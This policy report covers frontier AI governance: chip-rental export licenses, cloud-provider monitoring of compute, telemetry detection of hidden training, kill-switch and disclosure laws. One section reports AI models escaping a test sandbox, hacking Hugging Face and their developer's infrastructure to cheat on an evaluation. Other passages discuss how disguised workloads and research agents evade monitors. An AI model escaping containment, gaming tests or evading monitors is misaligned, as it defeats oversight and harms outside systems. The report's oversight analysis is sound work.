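The main argument against the bill is that a pause would delay the benefits of better AI. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" in a statement published by ITIF (2026). He said more capable systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He was responding to the announcement on September 3, before the sponsors had introduced the bill. People could keep using released models during the pause, so they would lose only what better models could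 have added, though that might still be a lot. When Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause after the midterms, one person who claimed to have terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI-powered research might save his life, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Besides worrying about authoritarian states, he believes AI can be built safely, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He and Scholz differ mainly on whether AI can be built safely. A year without better medicines is worth accepting if catastrophe is the most likely outcome, but a pause of unknown length is hard to justify if careful companies can manage the risk.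 Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, takes a position in between, praising Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but saying a "more measured approach" was necessary.

The bill is still in committee and will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Ansari, one of its original sponsors, wants the new Democratic majorities to take up a pause and a ban on their first day. Trump would probably veto both, since he told the United Nations in September that he would "only encourage superintelligence". If the sponsors reintroduce the bill, they could exempt safety fixes from the pause and say whether "modified" includes changes to a scaffold.

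## The US license rule for renting out advanced chips

Since November 19, 2026, the US Commerce Department has required a license when data centers abroad give companies from China and certain other countries access to large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips. The department adds up the chips that customers can use, whereas Sanders and Casar's bill would add up the operations that went into training a model. With one exception, it doesn't matter what customers run on the chips.

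The rule comes from the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), although BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. It is meant to stop companies that cannot legally buy the best chips from renting them in a third country.

### Twelve million TPP in chips

The license requirement applies to hardware. A supplier needs a license to ship advanced chips or servers abroad, or to move them between or within foreign countries, if it knows they are going to a data center that gives covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba is therefore covered, because Alibaba has its headquarters in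 China.

TPP is total processing performance, which measures a chip's speed:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, which leaves the TPP unchanged. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) estimates how much hardware it takes to exceed the threshold:

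| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

At $2 an hour per chip, 758 H100s rent for about $13 million a year, far less than a frontier developer spends. But a patient customer could still do a lot with 757. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips would take a little over a year to reach the 10²⁵ operations in Sanders and Casar's bill, or about four months to train a model like DeepSeek-V3. Even at a tenth of their peak speed, they could run about 3,800 research agents, each producing 100 tokens a second on a 100-billion-parameter model.

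BIS counts the access that covered companies receive at one data center or across linked data centers, meaning facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". The link can be digital, so a provider cannot avoid the rule by splitting a training run between two connected buildings.

The definition does not seem to stop a customer from renting 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and connecting the sites to do so would probably make them count as linked. But research agents can work separately much of the time, so the rule is better suited to limiting large training runs than to limiting automated AI research.

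Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers that train or provide models for covered companies. This makes it harder for covered companies to rent chips through somebody else. If a Singapore startup rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a firm in Beijing, the license requirement applies even if nobody in Beijing logs in.

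The rule does not cover chips installed in the United States, because they have not been exported. A Chinese company triggers the license requirement if it rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, but not if it rents them in Virginia.

### What a supplier has to find out

A supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking questions because, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out, "knowledge" under US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS expects a chip seller to consider the data center's customers as well as the data center itself. The seller must obtain and keep records of the data center's know-your-customer (KYC) checks, including whether anyone from a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS added the ownership question to stop companies from avoiding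 the rule through restructurings and spinoffs.

If the data center can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use. The seller must resolve the doubt before shipping anything. BIS can ask the seller for the paperwork, so it doesn't need to inspect a server hall in Malaysia to hold up a shipment. But a front company whose real owner stays hidden could still pass the checks.

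The rule also applies to chips already installed. Suppose a data center in Malaysia bought 2,000 H100s to serve local banks and now wants to rent 800 of them to a Chinese AI developer. The chips don't move, but BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, so the operator needs a license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this holds even if the operator had no part in the original purchase. American operators abroad are not exempt. Suppliers that ship chips without a license must notify the recipients of this licensing duty.

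Data centers that already provided such services when the rule took effect have 90 days to get a license. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed the deadline of February 17, 2027 in guidance on December 1. BIS will decide on licenses case by case. An operator that continues without one could "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat because the business regularly needs new chips.

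This part of the rule is also the least clear. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS does not say which existing prohibition these licenses would lift. The 90-day provision applies to data centers that provide "significant" computing power. BIS does not define "significant" there, but it seems to mean the same 12,000,000 TPP.

### How renting became a way around the controls

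The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to chips shipped to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS did not say whether the extended controls covered renting out the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced US chips.

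Chinese developers rented many advanced chips abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in Southeast Asian data centers owned by non-Chinese companies, according to Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*. The practice grew after April 2025, when the US government tightened controls on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had been selling in China. An executive at a Singapore data center, quoted in The Independent Singapore's *China's AI champions shift training to Southeast Asia* (2025), called renting an "obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted top performance without breaking the law.

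The Biden administration had tried to control the spread of chips much more broadly. Its AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025, required a license to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule exempted 18 allies and partners and set caps for many other countries. Each customer could also receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. That is more than twice the new threshold, although the old limit applied to chips shipped in a year rather than to access.

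The Diffusion Rule also restricted exports of the parameters of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, so cloud providers had a reason to ask what a foreign customer was doing. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised them to find out whether a customer intended to export the model it was training, and to apply for a license if necessary.

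In May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded most of it only in November 2026, so for 18 months companies had good reason to think they could legally rent chips to Chinese customers.

BIS now says that some of this business was already illegal, because it reads the 2023 rule as requiring a license if a covered company was the main remote user of a data center, with more than half of the center's computing power. It asks companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. An operator that rented 200 of a data center's 300 H100s to a Chinese developer might therefore be expected to report itself, even though the data center is far below the new threshold.

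### Can BIS license a service?

BIS previously advised the opposite, that "providing computational capacity" was not subject to the export rules because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. Cloud companies had relied on this understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

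The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as shipments of them, and punish violations. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it lacked this power. That support makes it harder for BIS to argue now that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already gave it the power.

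The best argument for BIS is that its rule still regulates hardware. Export law has long let the government control what foreign buyers use American goods for, and a seller that ships chips to a data center for a prohibited use is still exporting chips. This argument works well for new shipments but is weaker for chips that a data center already owns, because calling a new rental contract a "transfer" comes close to licensing the service itself.

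A court would not have to defer to BIS's reading of the law and might want clearer authorization from Congress for a policy this important. But the 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Companies may also hesitate to sue an agency whose licenses they need. Individuals such as Bernstein, not software companies, brought the best-known lawsuits against the encryption controls of the 1990s.

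Congress may settle much of this first. The AI Overwatch Act includes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centers. It would also ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, for at least 18 months. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to put the act in the annual defense bill. Congress still has to pass that bill, but it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

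The package also contains the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Tracking would help against smuggling, but not against illegal renting, because a rented chip stays where its owner said it would be. Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia has now announced that it will require some of its foreign cloud customers to use software that can locate their processors.

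### Early effects and enforcement

The best evidence so far that the rule matters comes from Moonshot, a Beijing company that rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign providers. It normally releases a major model every six months. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), it expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. Chinese data centers could not make up the shortfall, and Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, might not come out until about mid-2027.

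This is one of the few figures for how much a US rule could slow a Chinese competitor, which matters for Amodei's argument about the American lead. But it comes from an anonymous source and describes a complete cutoff, whereas BIS might still grant licenses. It also applies to a company that is unusually dependent on foreign data centers. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely on them more than developers that combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones do.

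The delay at another Chinese developer, Z.AI, is harder to attribute to the rule. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. By then the project was already late, partly because American companies had become better at blocking the distillation of their models. The chip rule could push the release into 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects distillation controls to affect updates to existing models first, and limits on rented compute to do more damage to the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models.

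Chinese companies are already looking for alternatives. Moonshot is trying to rent more chips in Europe, but the rule applies there too, so it would need a provider that has a license or stays under the threshold. Moonshot also plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether such chips can sustain long training runs. If they can, the rule will affect Chinese developers less, and the US government will have less influence over what those developers build.

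Suppliers seem to be taking the rule seriously. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia told partners to stop delivering servers to four Southeast Asian countries. It adds that Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. The pause in deliveries may have more to do with another part of the rule, which requires a license for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report monthly what they shipped, how much and to whom.

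Smuggling is a reason to doubt that everyone will comply. Banned chips worth $1 billion entered China over a few months from April 2025, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. Lau and colleagues report allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer, helped supply restricted chips to China. Renting leaves fewer physical traces than smuggling because no hardware passes through customs.

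BIS can seek up to 20 years in prison for willful violations of export law and can bar a foreign company from receiving American technology. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) adds that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or new license requirements. But BIS has to discover the violation first. A bill from Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner would let it employ up to 25 outside specialists at a time, and another would give the government ten years instead of five to bring a case. The senators argue that smuggling operations often take longer than five years to uncover and prosecute, according to The Siasat Daily's *US senators target China tech loopholes*. Twenty-five specialists could check only a small share of rental contracts around the world, so BIS will depend mostly on what sellers and data centers tell it.

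### What a license based on activity would need

BIS has shown that a government can require licenses for large amounts of rented compute and make chip sellers help enforce them. But this rule would do little to restrict automated AI research in general, because the license depends on who the customer is. The rule would not apply to an American developer that used an entire data center in Norway to run agents that rewrite its next model's training code, but a Chinese bank that used 760 H100s in the same building to detect fraud would trigger the license requirement.

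The one exception based on use is for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for online stores and social media. A data center can provide computing power for such a system without a license if the chip supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The customer may use the computing power only for recommendations, and the system may not generate new content. The license requirement therefore already depends on what the customer runs, at least on paper, but a customer could train a language model overnight on chips that recommend videos during the day, and the supplier's report would not reveal it.

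An earlier BIS policy considered both the customer's activity and its nationality. In May 2025, the agency warned that training AI models for Chinese companies could be a sign of military intelligence work or weapons development, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains.

A license for automated AI research would first have to define the restricted activity. The best definition considered for Khanna's ban, AI work on a frontier model that no person has reviewed, would work here too. The customer would declare what it planned to run and face penalties for lying. Someone would then have to check the declaration against the customer's own records. A chip seller can ask who rents its chips but can't see the training code, and a cloud provider normally doesn't inspect that code.

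BIS would also have to treat changes of use differently. It can require authorization when a data center switches from serving local banks to serving a Chinese AI developer, because such switches are rare. But a frontier developer can move chips from answering customers' questions to running research agents within minutes, perhaps several times a day. No agency could approve every switch, so the license would have to cover a developer's research for a set period and limit what its agents may do.

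The threshold would need to cover all the compute a developer uses, including compute at unconnected sites, because a developer can spread research agents across them. It would also have to include chips the developer owns. Otherwise, a company that rents chips would need a license, while Google could do the same research on its own chips without one.

Export law cannot do this for data centers inside the United States, where much of the work takes place. The Remote Access Security Act comes closer to an activity test. It would let the Commerce Department require a license when the use of remote equipment could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). But the bill covers foreign access to American technology. Congress would have to pass a different law to license an American company's research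 on its own chips in the United States.

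## Cloud providers as record keepers and enforcers

If Congress licensed AI research, someone would have to check what the licensed companies ran on their chips. Cloud providers are an obvious choice to check rented chips, because they already bill customers for the machines and can switch them off. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report any who trained large models, but the rule appears never to have taken effect.

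### Four jobs for a provider

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, compare cloud providers to banks, which must know their customers, keep records and stop illicit payments. They propose four roles, each of which could become a legal duty:

- As a securer, the provider protects its customers' models from theft. Normal security stops opportunistic thieves but not hackers backed by a government, so a law could set a higher standard for data centers that can train frontier models.
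- As a record keeper, it logs how many chips each large customer uses and for how long. After an accident, investigators could use the log to find out who trained the model.
- As a verifier, it checks what customers say. A customer with enough chips for a reportable training run might say that it trained several small models instead, and the provider would compare that claim with its own measurements.
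- As an enforcer, it refuses chips to a developer that lacks a required license, or stops a run that exceeds the approved amount of compute.

The provider would keep most of the records to itself and contact the government only when a law required it or when it suspected a violation. The duties would apply only to the few customers with enough chips for frontier work. Providers already keep such records and suspend accounts, but verification is harder, and a provider generally can't shut down a particular model without looking at its customer's code or data.

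### The 2024 customer-identification rule

The US proposal began as a measure against hackers who rented American servers, used them for attacks and moved on before anyone could trace the activity. On January 19, 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers. President Biden's order of October 2023 also called for reports on AI training. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), combined both measures.

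The Commerce Department's proposed rule would have required US providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP address. Providers would also have had to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. If a provider couldn't verify an identity, it would have had to take a step such as monitoring the account more closely or closing it. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to run checks too.

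A provider would also have had to report any foreign customer that used its machines to train a large model with potential for malicious hacking. The Secretary of Commerce would have decided which models counted. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that the duty would have covered transactions that "could result" in such training, and that a provider could not have avoided it through willful blindness.

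Neither duty applied to American customers. Under Biden's order, American developers reported their own large training runs, and nobody was responsible for checking those reports. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to keep records on domestic frontier developers as well, so that the government could compare those records with the developers' reports.

The comment period closed on April 29, 2024. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the goal but predicted that the checks would be ineffective, create new privacy risks and make American providers less competitive. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, found "fatal flaws" in the proposal. One problem was that providers would have had to verify every foreign customer, even someone renting one small server. A rule limited to customers with thousands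 of AI chips would avoid most of that burden.

In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, including its instruction to require training reports. The identity checks were based on a separate order that Trump had issued in 2021. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, and the Commerce Department does not seem to have issued a final version since. The November 2026 chip rule requires chip sellers to ask about the customers of data centers abroad, but it does not place a general duty on American cloud providers.

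### What a provider can see without reading customer data

Customers' bills show how many chips they rented and for how long, so a provider can roughly estimate the most compute each customer could have used. At 40% of peak speed, 40,000 H100s would take about 72 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order. A customer that rented 20,000 for a month could have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the provider could rule out a reportable run on its own machines from the bill alone.

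A customer above the limit might still have done nothing reportable, because the same chips could have trained a hundred small models or answered the public's questions. Other measurements can help narrow this down:

| What the provider can measure | What it can infer | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and hours of use | The most compute the customer could have used | Whether it went into one job or many |
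| Traffic between machines | Which machines are working on the same job | What the job is for |
| Traffic to and from the internet | Whether the machines are serving outside users | What those users are doing |
| Power use | How hard the chips are working, and often whether they are training a model | What the model is learning |

Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud providers and found that providers often collect such data already, to improve their services. But some customers rent "bare metal" machines and control all the software on them. The provider still runs the network but may not be able to take readings from inside the machines.

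Customers can also split a job among several providers, each of which sees only part of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposed safeguard in which providers add up a customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the legal threshold. Heim and colleagues write that a new generation of models has usually needed about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold were just above today's largest runs, a developer would need more than ten big providers to hide a next-generation run. That reasoning applies to a single giant run and offers little reassurance about research agents, which can work at unconnected sites.

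### Telling training from inference

In each training step, a model processes some examples, calculates how its parameters should change, and then updates them. Inference, or running a finished model, involves only the first of these. The speed of the update depends mostly on the chip's memory, so the chip's power use drops briefly during each update, leaving a recognizable pattern.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect machine-learning training from the readings that Nvidia chips routinely report, including power, temperature and memory use. They took readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. Their program distinguished training from other jobs with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other jobs as training.

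That error rate would make most alarms false when training runs are rare. If a provider checked 1,000 inference jobs and 10 training runs, it would probably catch all ten runs but also flag about 31 inference jobs, so about three out of four alarms would be false. The provider could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more training runs.

Readings from the chip are also only as trustworthy as the software that reports them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their program sorted jobs into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not encountered. Disguising training jobs made them harder to recognize but slowed them by 28% to 69%.

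Both results are encouraging for rules on large training runs. But Gargiulo and Kulp tested one chip and models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, while Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time. Data centers run thousands of chips on many jobs at once.

### Why automated AI research blends in

A research agent might read some results, write code, train a small model on a few chips for an hour, and start again. Most of this is inference and ordinary computing, with short bursts of training. A monitoring program could label each task correctly and still fail to detect that together they amount to AI research.

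Each piece of this activity also resembles legitimate work. A bank that uses a coding agent to rewrite its payment software produces much the same inference workload as a developer whose agent rewrites training code. The small experiments don't stand out because many companies train small models to detect fraud or predict sales. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) represents a data center as one dominant job over a background of smaller training and fine-tuning jobs. An agent's experiments would be part of that background.

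Another option is to measure total inference. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud providers could track when customers use much more compute to run a model than its developer used to train it. A large group of research agents could reach that point within months, but so could a popular chatbot. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) raises a similar doubt about detecting misuse, such as searching for security holes, because the heavy inference involved may not be unusual enough for a provider to notice.

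Network traffic is a better clue. A chatbot sends its answers out to users, while most of what internal research agents write stays inside the data center. A provider might therefore notice that a customer had moved half its chips from serving users to internal work, but it still couldn't tell whether the agents were improving the next model or doing unrelated work, such as fixing the payroll system.

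Some research doesn't involve the provider's largest customers, because a small group can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and run agents on its own machines. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites this as a reason rules for a few large cloud companies can't cover all inference.

For large customers, the most practical approach is for the customer to declare what it is doing and the provider to look for inconsistencies, as Heim and colleagues suggest for training. If a developer declared only chatbot traffic but little of its output left the data center, it would have to explain why. Someone who could read the code, probably from outside the cloud provider, would then have to judge the explanation.

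### Who reports on whom

The scheme works best when a company independent of the AI developer owns the chips. But Google owns the chips it uses, and Meta and xAI have also built large data centers for their own models. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to these companies, so that none could avoid them by calling its research internal use, but each would still be reporting on itself.

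Other developers rent computing from providers that have a financial stake in them. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy a reported $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years. Oracle could log OpenAI's chip use, but cutting OpenAI off would endanger one of Oracle's largest sources of income. Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic and own shares in it, so a report that stopped Anthropic's research could reduce the value of their investments.

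Heim and colleagues recognize that such ties encourage collusion. They suggest direct inspections, protection for whistleblowers and operating licenses for data centers. A public registry of who owns advanced chips would at least stop a company from hiding a whole cluster. They also consider using antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships, but this would be slow and would not affect a company that owns its data centers.

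Technical monitoring is also harder when a company runs AI in its own data center. A cloud tenant can't normally alter the provider's instruments, but an owner controls all the software and could report false readings. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would then require tamper-resistant chips. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe would belong to the auditor, but somebody would have to install it and probably monitor it on site. Researchers have proposed similar equipment for verifying agreements between countries. At a data center that Google owns, the government would have to do the checking itself or send an outside evaluator, without a cloud provider as an intermediary.

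### Privacy and trade secrets

Even a basic log of chip use can be valuable to a competitor. It could show when a developer started training its next large model, how big the run was and whether it had to be restarted. Google would be collecting this information about Anthropic, which competes with Google's own AI division. Sharing logs among providers to catch customers that split their work across them would spread the information further and could raise antitrust concerns.

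Foreign customers also worry that American authorities can demand data from American companies. In 2022, the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. Europe's highest court has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. If only American providers had to report on their customers, some customers would move elsewhere.

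Heim and colleagues answer that the scheme concerns a few large companies, and that European data protection law mainly protects individuals. They would also let providers report suspected violations instead of handing over every measurement. This would protect most customers, but it depends on providers being willing to suspect their own paying customers.

Their technical answer is confidential computing. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area and issue a signed statement about it, such as how much compute it used, without revealing the code or data. Developers could prove they had stayed under a limit while keeping their methods secret. The technique still needs testing at scale. A chip may be able to certify which program it ran, but it could not certify whether a person had read and understood the program first, which is the most important question for automated research.

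Controls built into the chips draw a stronger objection. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a government mechanism for examining what chips compute would be at best a mandatory security vulnerability and at worst a back door for watching all AI computing. Metering power from outside the chip is easier to justify because it reveals much less.

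### When the customer is known and the software is the problem

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment meant to keep them off the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, reported that the models did this to cheat on an evaluation of hacking ability. The models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident primarily to an unreleased research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. The models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

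ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also reached customer environments at other AI infrastructure services. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

No identity check would have prevented this attack. OpenAI is among the best-known customers a cloud provider could have, and it would have passed every test in the 2024 proposal. OpenAI did not intend the attack, so an honest declaration would have described a routine safety evaluation. Once software is working inside someone else's account, identity records can mislead because they identify the account's owner, who is the victim.

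The other duties would have been more useful. Logs can help investigators reconstruct what happened, and a provider might notice internet traffic from machines that a customer had declared isolated. Companies would also need a way to reach one another quickly, since a victim may be the first to notice an attack but be unable to stop the machines behind it.

Stopping a model from the outside would be crude, however. A provider can suspend an account or disconnect machines, but it usually doesn't know which machines are running the model. Suspending a developer's whole account could also cut off millions of people who use the developer's products.

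### A shutdown duty for developers

The developer knows which machines run which model, so it can shut down one model and leave the others running. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and Moran introduced on July 23, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

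The power to slow a system is useful because an official may hesitate to shut down a product that hospitals and businesses rely on. But the consultation takes time, and agents can do a lot in an hour. In practice, the developer's own staff would have to notice the problem and act first. OpenAI had warning signs weeks before the breach.

The bill would cover automated AI research, or another incident like the one in July, only if Congress removed the exclusions for structured testing and for systems that a company doesn't offer to others. A developer can use a model to build its successor long before selling the model. Congress could also require cloud providers to disconnect machines on a valid order if the developer failed to act. Homeland Security could then turn to the cloud provider when OpenAI or Anthropic runs a model on rented chips, but it would have no second company to turn to when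 Google runs a model in its own data center.

Neither the developer nor the cloud provider can shut down every copy of a model. Once the model's parameters have been published or stolen, the developer can no longer turn it off. A provider hosting such a copy could shut it down, but would first have to learn that the copy was there.

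## Disclosure laws in California, New York and the European Union

California and the European Union already require developers of frontier models to disclose how they manage the most serious risks, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027. These laws apply whether a developer owns its chips or rents them. None restricts automated AI research, though they could help a regulator notice it. A company that had handed its AI research to its own models would mostly not have to disclose that it had done so.

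### Who has to disclose what

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is a compromise. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside safety audits and a way to shut models down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). SB 1047 would also have required cloud providers to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53 as a lighter law that lets companies fill in the requirements as best practices develop.

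AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, which covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. Most duties fall on large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators.

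The law narrowly defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping somebody with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

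New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is now much like California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amendment that brought them closer, and Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the governor's signature to March 27, 2026. The amended text in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's definitions word for word. But it also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can add reporting requirements by regulation, at the large developers' expense. That office could ask for figures on automated research without a new law.

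The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta refused. Under the code, signatories submit a first incident report within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

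| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Confidential summary, normally every three months | No separate regular report |
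| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

### Models that a company never releases

Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party, though lending it to an outside tester doesn't count. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, has it write and run the training code for a successor, and releases only the successor in June. The June transparency report would describe the successor, and the January model would never need its own report, even though it did the research.

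Two parts of SB 53 apply to internal deployment. A large developer's framework must describe how the company reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally" and how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it chooses another reasonable schedule.

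A company could meet both duties without revealing how much of its research is done by AI. The law doesn't define "extensively", and a shallow assessment produces a short summary. The definition of catastrophic risk is a bigger obstacle, because it requires a single incident. If a company's models gradually took over more of its research and its staff understood less of it, there might be no incident to assess.

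According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The remaining protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those duties who notices that agents are training the next model would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

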